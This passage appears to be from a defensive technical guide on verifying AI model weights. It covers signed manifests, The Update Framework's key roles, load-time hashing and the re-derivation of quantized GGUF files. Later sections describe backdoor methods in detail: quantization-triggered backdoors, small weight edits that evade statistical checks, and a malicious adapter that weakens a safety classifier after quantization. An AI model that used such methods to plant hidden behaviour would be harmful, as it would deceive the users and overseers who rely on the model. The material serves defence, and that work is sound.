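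None of this works unless the company's first pin is correct. If the company computes the digest from files that an attacker has already replaced, the pin will protect the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano advise scanning and verifying a model before copying it, but scanners can miss a backdoor, so the source of the digest matters more. The company can take the digest from a signed manifest and get the developer's public key from somewhere other than the hub. It can also ask another customer who downloaded the model months earlier to compare digests. If they match, nobody has replaced the files since the earlier download, but an attacker may have replaced them before then.

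### Rollback and freeze attacks

An attacker who cannot sign anything can still misuse old signatures. In a rollback attack, the attacker serves a release older than one the client has already seen. The client is the software that fetches updates, such as the loader on a serving machine. The storage attacker in the running example could do this by overwriting the current model and its signature with last year's.

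In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving files the client has already seen, so the client does not learn of newer ones. A company that pins a digest also stays on an old version, but it chooses to do so and knows the date on which it will stop.

A digest pin prevents a rollback while it is in force, but a public key pin does not, because the same key may have signed both releases. Neither pin reveals a freeze, since the old files are the ones the company expects. The Update Framework's *Security* page explains that a client cannot always obtain an update while an attacker is answering its requests, but it should be able to detect that it may be missing one.

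### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open-source design for delivering software updates even when an attacker has some of the signing keys. It grew out of Thandy, the updater for the anonymity network Tor. Samuel and colleagues presented TUF in 2010. Among the systems they examined, those that signed their files relied on a single key's signature, and none of those used signed files to ensure that update information was reasonably recent.

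TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys and a signed metadata file that describes the updates.

- The root role lists the keys that clients should trust for every role, and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role lists the files on offer, with their sizes and digests. For the example model it would list all 35 files.
- The snapshot role lists the latest version of each targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new ones. The 2010 paper calls it the release role.
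- The timestamp role signs a short statement, at frequent intervals, of which snapshot is the latest.

Each metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. According to The Update Framework's specification, a client looks for an update in five steps:

1. It starts with the root file that came with its software and fetches any newer ones in order. It accepts version *N* + 1 only if enough keys from version *N* and enough keys from version *N* + 1 have signed it. The newest root file must not have expired.
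2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number, which must not be lower than the last one it saw.
3. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp names and makes the same checks. It also rejects the snapshot if any targets file in it has gone back to a lower version.
4. It fetches the targets file that the snapshot names, and checks its signature and expiry date.
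5. It downloads the model and compares each file's digest with the one in the targets file.

The client can detect a rollback from the version numbers and a freeze from the expiry dates. If the timestamp file expires after one day, an attacker without any keys can hide an update for at most a day before the client reports a problem. Samuel and colleagues recommend a short life for the timestamp file, though repositories whose mirrors (copies on other servers) synchronise once a day need it to last at least one to two days. They suggest that the targets file should last roughly until the next expected release and the root file can last several years. An attacker who can set back the client's clock can make it accept any of these files after they expire.

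Rollback protection also depends on the client keeping a record of the metadata it has accepted, which the specification requires. If a company creates new serving machines from a fixed disk image, each one starts with only the version numbers in that image, so it is less protected against rollback. Expiry dates still limit an attacker, because the new machine will reject last year's timestamp file as expired.

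Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this repeated signing, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of TUF and says that it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That objection is reasonable for a company that changes its model twice a year, after speaking to the developer, but weaker for a large group of machines that fetch updates automatically, because updates could stop without anyone noticing.

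TUF does not secure the first pin. The client's software must come with a trusted root file, and the specification says that TUF does not make it safe to install arbitrary new software. If an attacker supplies the first root file, every later check will accept updates signed by the attacker.

### What each stolen key allows

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with enough keys to sign for each role, assuming the attacker can also answer the client's requests. The last column covers combinations of files that never existed together in the repository, such as a new model with an outdated version of the filter that screens its answers.

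| Roles whose keys the attacker holds | Deliver a malicious model | Freeze updates | Mix old and new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until any other metadata expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until any other metadata expires | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
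| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The protection described in the entry for the targets role alone is weaker than it looks, because the timestamp key has to be on a networked machine to sign automatically. Some projects automate the snapshot role as well. Someone who breaks into that machine may get both keys, and would then need only the targets keys to attack customers. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the timestamp role, and possibly the snapshot role, may not be a major obstacle. The specification therefore forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on for the files they install.

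The root and targets roles should also require signatures from several keys. With a threshold of *t* out of *n*, an attacker who has *t* − 1 keys cannot sign for the role. Samuel and colleagues consider even two out of two worthwhile for a small project if the keys are on separate systems. Keys kept in one place offer no more security than a single key.

The submission attacker needs none of these keys. Samuel and colleagues treat an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed as if they had the key, but they assume that the project's internal processes are secure. If someone adds backdoored files to the release before the targets role signs it, TUF will deliver them as the genuine update.

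### Replacing a stolen key

When a developer discovers that a signing key has been stolen, customers need a new key from a source they can trust. Fedora, a Linux distribution, faced this problem in August 2008 after an intruder reached the server on which it signed software. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora sent users the new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had.

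In The Update Framework (TUF), the root role authorises key replacement. If an attacker has stolen targets keys, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that leaves those keys out. They can replace stolen root keys in the same way, provided the attacker has fewer than the number required to sign. The new root file must meet both the old signature threshold and the new one, so if the old file requires two signatures and the new one three, it needs signatures from two of the old keys and three of the new. If the attacker has enough root keys to sign, the developer has to deliver new ones by some other route, and the TUF specification advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over customers' machines.

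An attacker may also have set the version numbers very high, so that genuine releases look like rollbacks. To recover, clients delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the keys for those roles.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier timeline stole the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys on day 0. The developer finds out on day 20 and publishes a new root file the same day. When the company updates on day 30, its client first fetches the new root file, then rejects anything signed only with the stolen keys.

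This works only if the client receives the new root file. An attacker who controls the server can withhold it, and the client will keep trusting the stolen keys until its current root file expires. That could take years with the multi-year expiry that Samuel and colleagues consider reasonable for some projects. A shorter expiry would limit the damage, but the root keys would have to come out of storage more often, and clients that had been offline for a long time would have an expired root file. The company can reduce the risk by also checking for new root files on a server that the attacker is unlikely to control.

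TUF works well with a digest pin because a TUF client reports that an update exists but leaves installation to the application. The company can therefore stay on its pinned model while receiving signed, recent information about newer ones.

### Using TUF for models

TUF is well established for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *The Update Framework graduates from the Linux Foundation’s Cloud Native Computing Foundation* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Docker, IBM and Red Hat among TUF's users. The article does not show that any of them delivers model weights through TUF, so a company that wants these protections for a model should ask its hub or developer whether they use TUF.

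A hub could use the targets role to delegate signing to developers, with each developer's keys valid only for that developer's models. Someone who stole one developer's keys could not sign anyone else's models. Delegation would also make abandoned account names less dangerous, because someone who registered an old name would not have the keys for its models, as long as the hub did not assign those models to the new owner's keys.

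The size of the snapshot file would be a problem on a large hub. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, the main repository of Python libraries, with a separate delegated role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. The snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, and it changed whenever a developer added a new version of a library. At the same size per entry, a snapshot of Hugging Face's two million models would be about 375 MB, or 115 MB compressed. The specification offers ways to shrink the snapshot, such as leaving out digests and file lengths. A developer who ran a separate TUF repository for 20 models would need a snapshot of only a few kilobytes.

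## Checking the files when the model is loaded

A pin has no effect until software hashes the files and compares the result with it. An attacker who replaces the files after that comparison can get a backdoored model into service as easily as if nobody had checked.

### From the hub to GPU memory

Suppose the company in the running example downloads its model from a hub and keeps it in cloud storage. The company then starts the serving software on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. The software reads the files from disk and copies the weights into the memory of the GPUs, the chips that run the model. The company or the hub can check the model at any of these points.

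| Point of the check | Interval in which a replacement goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Upload to the hub | From the hub's check until loading, including the download and all the time in the company's storage |
| Download | From the end of the check until loading, which may be months later |
| Admission to the cluster | From the moment the cluster accepts the workload until the serving software has read the files |
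| Reading from disk | None before loading, if the software hashes the same bytes that it loads, but later changes in memory go unnoticed |
| GPU memory | From one check to the next |

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it. It thinks a hub's own check adds little for users because they should verify the signature anyway. Checking at download is still useful, because a company that finds a bad file then has one copy to delete instead of one on every machine.

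A model may be loaded long after it is downloaded. KServe, an open-source system for serving models, can cache models on the machines that serve them (Spolti, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.18*). A check made when a model is cached can't detect later changes to the cache. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) calls for a check before every use, because insiders can reach internal storage, and cites an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

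Admission checks usually verify the container image, the package that holds the serving software. If the weights are in a separate storage volume, the image can pass the check even when the weights contain a backdoor.

### A file swapped after verification

Suppose a serving machine reads the model from a shared network volume, and the company runs the verification tool as a separate step before it starts the server. Someone could replace the files after the tool checks them but before the server loads them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap.

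| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The tool starts hashing the 30 weight files, one after another |
| 10:00:14 | It finishes the first file, which is genuine |
| 10:03:00 | An attacker overwrites the first file |
| 10:07:02 | The tool finishes the last file and reports success |
| 10:07:05 | The server opens the first file and loads the attacker's version |

The tool's report was correct for the bytes it read, but the server loaded different ones. Slow hashing made this easier by giving the attacker almost seven minutes to replace the first file. If the machine had copied the files to its own disk, then checked and loaded those copies, an attacker who could write only to the shared volume could not have changed them after the check.

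Developers can easily leave this gap open by accident. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, proposes a design meant to close it. But the paper's example loader for PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, reads the file to hash it and then passes the file's path to PyTorch, which opens the file again. An attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The loader also treats the signers' keys as optional, and without them it marks the model as verified whatever its digest. The listing is abridged, so a finished product might not have these flaws, but code copied from the listing would.

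### The load-time check, step by step

A correct check hashes the bytes that will run, and it happens inside the program that loads them or in a step that gives that program a copy nobody else can change. For the example model it would go as follows:

1. The loader fetches the manifest and its signature. It verifies the signature with the public key or identity in the machine's own configuration, and compares the manifest with the machine's pin if there is one.
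2. It compares the list of files in the manifest with the files it is about to load, and stops if any are missing or extra.
3. It reads each file once, into memory that other programs cannot write to, and computes the digest of that copy. It can do this one file at a time, so it needs about 5 GB of working memory and not 140 GB.
4. It compares the digest with the one in the manifest. If they match, it loads the weights from the copy in memory, without going back to the disk.
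5. If any file fails, it discards everything it has loaded and refuses to start. A missing signature counts as a failure. The server answers no requests until all 35 files have passed.
6. It records the time, the machine, the manifest's digest, the signer and the result, and sends this record to a system that the serving machine cannot alter.

The record matters most after a key theft, because the attacker's release will have passed the check with a valid signature and the company will need to know which machines loaded it and when.

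If the loader refuses to start when a file fails its check, an attacker who can write to storage can no longer plant a backdoor, but can still keep new machines from serving customers by changing one byte. The company can prepare by keeping a second copy of the approved model in separate storage, provided the loader checks that copy in the same way. A loader that logs a warning and continues would avoid the outage, but it would also load the backdoor.

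### How long it takes to hash 140 GB

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL (8,623 MB in their tests) took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The slowest hash function therefore processed about 332 MB per second. At that rate, one processor core would need 140,000 / 332 ≈ 422 seconds to hash the example model, which is the seven minutes in the timeline above.

The manifest has a separate digest for each file, so several cores can check different files at once. Each of the 30 weight files takes about 14 seconds to check, so *c* cores need roughly ⌈30/*c*⌉ × 14 seconds, where the brackets mean rounding up.

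| Cores | Most files for any one core | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 113 seconds |
| 10 | 3 | 42 seconds |
| 30 | 1 | 14 seconds |

Using more than 30 cores doesn't make the check any faster unless the tool splits the files. With 30 cores, the storage would also have to deliver about 10 GB per second.

These times are probably too high for SHA-256, because modern Intel and AMD processors have instructions that speed it up. Spoczynski and Melara's two estimates for SHA-256 on a CPU disagree. They give "several minutes" for a 100 GB model, but also 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. A company would do better to time the tool on its own machines.

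The delay that customers notice can be much smaller than the hashing time, since the machine has to read the files anyway. If the storage delivers 1 GB per second, reading the model takes 140 seconds. Four cores can hash the data faster than it arrives, so a loader that hashes while reading adds almost nothing to the start-up time. A separate verification step that reads all the files before loading adds at least another 140 seconds.

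### Merkle trees

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so a second core cannot speed up the hashing of a single file. A Merkle tree removes this restriction. The software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one digest, the root, remains.

For four blocks *b*₁ to *b*₄ with digests *hᵢ* = *H*(*bᵢ*), the root is

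*R* = *H*( *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any block changes its digest, the digest above it and so on up to *R*. A signature on *R* therefore covers all the data.

The blocks do not depend on one another, so thousands of processors can hash them at the same time. A tree also allows partial checks. To check *b*₃ against a trusted root, a machine needs only *b*₃, *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default in Sentry, the example model has about 17 million blocks and the tree has 25 levels above them. A machine can check any one block with 25 digests, or 800 bytes at 32 bytes each. Partial checks are useful when several machines share a large model and each loads only some of its layers.

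An ordinary manifest also allows partial checks, but at a coarser level. CoSAI points out that hubs often provide one model in several file formats, and that separate digests let users check only the format they load. A partial check is safe as long as the software loads only what it has checked.

A file's Merkle root differs from its ordinary SHA-256 digest and changes with the block size, so the signer and the verifier must use the same construction. A developer whose manifest lists ordinary digests would have to sign a new manifest listing Merkle roots before customers could use a tree to check the files.

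### Hashing on the GPU

Some serving systems use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to move weights from storage straight into GPU memory. A hashing program on the CPU never handles these bytes, so a company that relies on one has to give up either the faster route or the load-time check. Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive, so the company can keep both.

PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to hash them. Copying all the layers into one continuous block before hashing took as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8,623 MB for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately took only 54 MB and gave a digest for every layer, but it was usually the slowest. Hashing all the layers in place also took 54 MB and was usually the fastest.

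On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, this last method was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. If the 26-second CPU time was also for SHA3, as seems likely, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, the method was at most 30 times faster than the CPU on the A6000 and at most 52 times faster on an A100.

These speeds make a check at every load practical, but the comparison overstates the GPU's advantage. The CPU hashed the data sequentially, although the machine had 64 cores. Spreading SHA-256 over 30 of them might have come close to the A6000's best result, if the storage could supply data fast enough. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, while the example model would need at least three A6000s just to hold its weights.

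Sentry's model digest covers only the weights in GPU memory, so the company would have to check the chat template, tokenizer and configuration separately. Sentry also computes the digest after loading, so if the weights are in a pickle file, any malicious code in it could run first. For signing, Sentry copies the developer's private key into GPU memory, so a developer who keeps that key in a hardware device could not sign this way.

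Spoczynski and Melara make larger claims with less evidence. They write that their software cuts the verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and they promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but they report no timings for either figure. The second figure could apply only to data already in GPU memory, because by their own numbers the standard connection between main memory and a GPU carries 32 GB per second. Moving the example model over one such link would take more than four seconds. Their paper is better read as a design, and its protection against tampering with the check itself depends on Intel hardware features that they list as future work.

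### Attackers on the machine, and changes after loading

None of these methods stops the machine attacker, who can disable the check, make it report success for every file, or let it run correctly and then change the weights. Gan and Ghodsi exclude this attacker by assuming that the party running the verification is secure. A log entry from the machine proves little because the attacker can forge it. An outsider needs a report signed by hardware as proof that the check ran. The section on attestation covers these reports.

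An attacker may be able to alter weights in memory without controlling the whole machine. Spoczynski and Melara list several routes, including software bugs that let a program write outside its own memory and malicious devices that access GPU memory directly. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated another, in which a program flips bits in the memory of the GPU it runs on. On an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, a single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. A load-time check would not have detected the change because the files on disk were unaltered.

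The defence is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), a memory feature that detects and repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000 it slowed machine-learning workloads by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. That is a reasonable trade-off where strangers share a GPU, but less clearly so where the company runs all the programs on it.

GPUHammer ruined models rather than replacing them, and users would soon notice a classifier that was nearly always wrong. A hidden backdoor requires more precise changes. Tanveer put one into Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 chosen parameters. Repeating the hash while the model is running could detect either kind of change, and Spoczynski and Melara show a monitoring command that does this every 30 seconds. Repeated hashing would not help against someone who controls the machine, because they could falsify the result.

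### What serving systems check by default

The function that loads the model is the natural place to check its signature, since it already reads the model's bytes. Google (2023) aimed for machine-learning frameworks to build signing and verification into their functions for saving and loading models. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described integration into frameworks as a plan.

No common serving system appears to verify model signatures by default in 2026. The evidence is firmer for some systems than for others.

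| System | Automatic check | Signature check on the model |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NIM | Checksums of downloaded files | Separate manual procedure |
| KServe 0.18 | Identity of the server that supplies the model | None announced |
| vLLM 0.19.0 | None announced | None announced |
| Kubernetes | None for model files | Optional add-on at an early stage |

NIM, NVIDIA's packaged serving software, uses checksums to catch damaged downloads, but any checksum is only as trustworthy as the source of its expected value. For the signature, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users download a copy of the model and run the verification tool on it by hand. A valid result shows that this copy is genuine, but the check would not detect tampering with the separate copy that NIM downloads.

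Spolti lists many security changes in KServe's April 2026 release, including tighter limits on what a workload may do, but no check of model signatures. The announcement also mentions no such check in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models that is included in the release. Release notes mostly cover changes, so this suggests but doesn't prove that neither program checks signatures. KServe does check the certificate of the server from which it downloads a model, though users can switch this off. The certificate only identifies the server, so a compromised server would still pass.

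Kubernetes manages many of these clusters. According to Kubernetes (2023), checking signatures is a manual task even for container images, unless the administrator installs an admission controller, a program that can refuse to start a workload. By default, the controller described in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* checks only the parts of a cluster that have opted in.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that inserts a small program into each new workload that carries a particular label. The program runs first and verifies the model's signature, and the workload does not start if verification fails. This is the closest of these tools to a load-time check, but it has two gaps. Anyone who can edit the workload's description can leave out the label, and the serving software reads the files itself after the check, so the time-of-check gap remains. Sigstore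 classed the add-on as alpha software. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists a similar add-on among features that the company does not recommend for production.

A company can come close to the full procedure without modifying its serving software. It can copy the model to a local disk that only the verification program can write to, verify that copy, and then start the serving software with read-only access to it.

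## When the file that runs is not the file that was signed

A load-time check compares the files on the machine with the ones the developer signed, but many users never load the signed files. They run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the example model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB, plus some overhead. Quantization changes every digest, so the developer's signature does not cover the copy.

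The copy that runs often comes from someone the user doesn't know. Developers typically release only full-precision weights, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, and community members make the smaller files that people use. Most of these are in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file for programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, which run language models on ordinary computers. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

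A company can avoid relying on a stranger's quantized copy by verifying the signed original and quantizing it on its own machines. *AGENTQ* (2026) points out that common serving software can do the quantizing at load time with a single option. But the company has to download all 140 GB of the original, and the more elaborate methods take a lot of computation, which is why people download ready-made copies.

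### What determines a quantized file

In the simplest kind of quantization, the software divides each weight *w* in a group by a common scale *s* and rounds the result to a whole number, the code. With 4 bits there are 16 possible codes:

*c* = clip(round(*w*/*s*), −8, 7)

Clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest endpoint. The serving software later uses *s* × *c* as the weight. If *s* is 0.1, weights of 0.16 and 0.24 both get the code 2 and come back as 0.2.

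To make a file in one of the k-quant formats, the most widely used GGUF formats, the software tries slightly different scales for each block of 16 or 32 weights and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mind the Gap*. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai list five inputs that determine the finished file *Q*.

| Input | What it contains |
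|---|---|
| *W*, the weights | The full-precision model |
| *θ*, the recipe | The number format for each tensor (one of the arrays in which a model stores its weights) |
| *C*, the calibration input | Usually an importance matrix, or imatrix: statistics from running the model on sample text, which determine where rounding should be most accurate |
| *M*, the other parts | Tokenizer, chat template and descriptive metadata |
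| *E*, the environment | Version of the quantization software, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings |

A signature on the weights fixes only the first of these.

### Why the quantizer's own signature is not enough

The quantizer, the person who makes the copy, could sign it, but Liu and Tsai object that this would prove where the file came from, not that it is faithful to the original. A quantizer who changes some of the codes to plant a backdoor can still sign the altered file. The developer has signed *W* and the quantizer has signed *Q*, but neither signature links the two.

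To establish the link, someone has to repeat the quantization from the published inputs and check that the output is identical bit for bit. This process, called re-derivation, comes from reproducible builds, in which independent parties recompile a program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian Linux have passed such tests.

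### 198 repositories and no complete record

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository and read only its header (8 to 16 MB), then checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization software, the imatrix if there was one, and a record of the environment.

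None of the 198 passed, which was almost inevitable because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Publishers could still have described it on their model cards, but only 19 cards listed the llama.cpp release, and none listed the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings.

The figure of 0/198 measures record-keeping. It does not show that the files are impossible to reproduce, and it is not evidence of tampering. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the 198 files, or for 111 if the repository itself must supply the full-precision file. A verifier could guess the environment and check whether the digests match. Liu and Tsai did this successfully for at least three of the sampled files, but nobody has tried it on the rest.

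### Re-deriving eight files

They then tried the re-derivation on four repositories from one publisher who discloses more than most. The models were Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. Each repository had a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0), for eight files in all.

With only the information on the model cards, one of the eight files matched. Two settings were missing from the cards. The first was the recipe, which assigns a format to each tensor. A label such as Q4_K_M stands for a standard recipe, but the publisher had departed from it for three of the models. A verifier can copy the actual recipe from the header of the finished file, which lists each tensor's format.

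The second was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. A processor computing *a* × *b* + *c* can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or fuse the two steps and round only once. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 1.11 × 1.11 + 0.003. The exact product is 1.2321. If the processor rounds this to 1.23 before adding 0.003, it gets 1.233, which rounds to 1.23. If it fuses the steps, it gets 1.2351, which rounds to 1.24. A difference this small can lead the search for the best scale to a different value, and the codes in that block may change as a result.

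For the 0.8-billion-parameter model, both settings were necessary. Its Q4_K_M file has 335 tensors, and the table shows how many of them matched.

| Recipe used | ARM processor, default build | ARM with contraction off, or x86 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q4_K_M | 140 | 260 |
| Publisher's own | 193 | 335 |

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 (Intel and AMD) processors and five on ARM. Two of the ARM failures were harmless because the files differed only in how one tensor encoded zeros. The file that failed on both processors came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapted its code to the machine that compiled it. None of six environments reproduced that file, and the best attempt matched 170 of 339 tensors.

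The trial was small, covering eight files from one publisher, though a model from IBM's Granite family, quantized by the same publisher, gave a similar result. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, default builds on the two processor types gave different output for three of four formats. With contraction switched off, the output matched for all four. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A contributor had already proposed switching contraction off in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the change by September 2026.

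Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the imatrix for the 0.8-billion-parameter model from the sample text linked on its card, but none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the recomputed version changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact imatrix.

### A manifest of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything that went into the file, including the digest of *W*, the recipe, the digest of the imatrix and the environment. This manifest would give anyone what they need to rebuild the quantized file, whereas an ordinary manifest lists the files in a release. Independent rebuilders could then rebuild the file and publish whether it matched, so that most users would not have to do this themselves.

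In the running example, a rebuilder would verify the developer's signature on the original release, convert the release to a full-precision GGUF file, quantize that file as the manifest specifies, and compare digests. The rebuilder needs to check the conversion too, because the *W* in the manifest is normally the quantizer's own converted file rather than the file the developer signed. Liu and Tsai reproduced the conversion exactly, but for only one repository.

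Checking a random sample of the file reduces the rebuilder's computation but not the download. If an attacker has altered *m* of the *N* superblocks, the groups of 256 weights into which k-quants divide a model, a rebuilder who re-derives *k* superblocks at random detects the change with probability of at least 1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*). The example model has about 273 million superblocks. If 100 are altered, a 95% chance of detection takes about 8.2 million checks, or 3% of the file. The rebuilder still needs the original weights for those checks, and an ordinary digest can authenticate a 5 GB file only as a whole. Because the sample would touch all 30 weight files, the rebuilder would have to download all 140 GB.

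### Why a statistical test is a poor substitute

If nobody recorded the environment in which a model was quantized, someone who repeats the quantization may get a slightly different file even when the original quantizer was honest. A checker could allow for this by accepting small differences and rejecting large ones. Liu and Tsai measured how well that would work on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, expressing each change to a weight as a fraction of the standard deviation σ of the weights in its tensor.

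An honest rebuild with the other contraction setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014σ. Moving a 4-bit code up or down by one step typically changed a weight by 0.27σ, about 20 times as much. The test therefore counts the weights that moved by more than 0.1σ. It reliably detected randomly placed one-step edits once they affected 0.02% of the weights, provided the verifier knew which two environments to compare. A verifier who had to allow for any of five pairs of environments could detect the edits only once they affected about 0.2% of the weights, so roughly two million edits could go undetected in this model. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 changed only about 0.0002% of the parameters. The comparison is rough, because the models and the kinds of edit differ, and a second test that looks for the largest single change would catch a few big edits.

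A targeted attack can evade both tests. Before a model writes its next token, it scores every candidate. In this model, a token's score is the sum of *hᵢeᵢ*, where the *hᵢ* describe the text so far and the *eᵢ* are the weights in that token's row of a table. If an attacker changes each *eᵢ* by an inconspicuously small amount *δᵢ* with the same sign as *hᵢ*, the changes add up and raise the score by the sum of |*hᵢ*||*δᵢ*|.

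Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" in this way, without moving any weight by more than 0.1σ. The method failed on "two plus two equals", so editing one row is not always enough. These single next-word changes are well short of a working backdoor in a deployed assistant, but they show that the size of an edit is a bad guide to its effect. An exact comparison of digests detects an edit regardless of its size.

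### What an exact match cannot show

Re-derivation shows that the quantizer did the work honestly, but not that its inputs were safe. If the original model already contains a backdoor, an honest quantizer will copy it and every rebuilder will confirm the result. A quantizer might also choose a calibration input, the imatrix, that makes rounding least accurate where errors do the most harm. The manifest would record which imatrix was used, but not whether it was benign. Liu and Tsai do not claim to address either problem.

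A more awkward case is an original that behaves well until someone quantizes it. The attack exploits the fact that many different weights round to the same code. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, set it out in three stages:

1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out the range of values that would round to the same code. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.16 can lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25.
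3. The attacker trains the model again, this time on clean data, and after every step moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

A weight might end at 0.24 after the model is trained to unlearn a bad behaviour. The behaviour is gone at full precision, but quantization rounds the weight back to 0.2 and the behaviour returns.

With k-quants the scale depends on the whole block, so an attacker cannot compute the ranges exactly. Egashira and colleagues estimated narrower ranges from the rounding error, and the attack still worked. They measured how often Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detectable security flaws. The unmodified model scored 71.5%. Their altered version scored 99.9% at full precision, which would have made it look safer than the original, but 20.0% in the Q4_K_M format. A single altered model could also target nine formats at once, with scores between 11.3%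 and 44.4% after quantization.

The attacker still has to anticipate how the model will be quantized. Dardini and colleagues altered translation models so that, in tests, they did not confuse friendly and hostile forces at full precision but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The attack carried over to other quantization methods to varying degrees, depending on the method and the model. The military messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to teach. Liu and Tsai ran Egashira and colleagues' code on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working attack, though they describe that run as preliminary.

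A storage attacker cannot use this method against a signed original, because the altered weights would fail verification. The attacker must either be able to get the original signed or be a publisher who was malicious from the start. Testing the quantized model as well as the original is a sensible precaution. Such tests would have found the bad behaviour in these demonstrations, because it appeared on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could add a secret trigger that would make it as hard to detect as other backdoors.

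Adding random noise to the weights before quantization can also disrupt the attack, since it pushes some weights out of their ranges. Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount differed by a factor of ten between two models, and that too much noise made the model worse. Noise also complicates re-derivation, because nobody else could reproduce the file unless whoever quantized the model published the exact noise or a seed that generates it.

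### Adapters

Many companies customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the serving software adds to the original ones. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, *B* and *A* have about 131,000 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The base model's files do not change, so their signature remains valid whatever the adapter does.

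*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes only a malicious adapter. The base model is genuine, and its owner quantizes it honestly, using a method the attacker does not know. The attacker trains the adapter to respond to the rounding errors that quantization leaves in the base model.

One of their adapters, for Llama 3.1 8B, classifies content as safe or unsafe. With the full-precision base model, it wrongly labeled requests about a restricted subject "safe" 7.33% of the time, the same rate as the benign adapter it imitated. With the base model quantized to the 4-bit format NF4, its rate rose to 70.67%, while the benign adapter's was 7.67%. Across the five quantization methods used in its training, its rate ranged from 47.67% to 94%.

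Re-derivation would find nothing wrong here, since every file is what its publisher meant it to be. Li and colleagues propose testing the adapter twice on the same labelled inputs, once with the full-precision base and once with the quantized one. For each group of inputs, the tester computes

*H* = (answers that were right before quantization and wrong after it) / (inputs in the group)

and rejects the adapter if *H* exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. Looking at groups separately matters because a failure on one subject could disappear in the average. The test does depend on having inputs on the subject the attacker chose, and the company has to repeat it whenever it changes how it quantizes the base.

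### Templates and wrapper code

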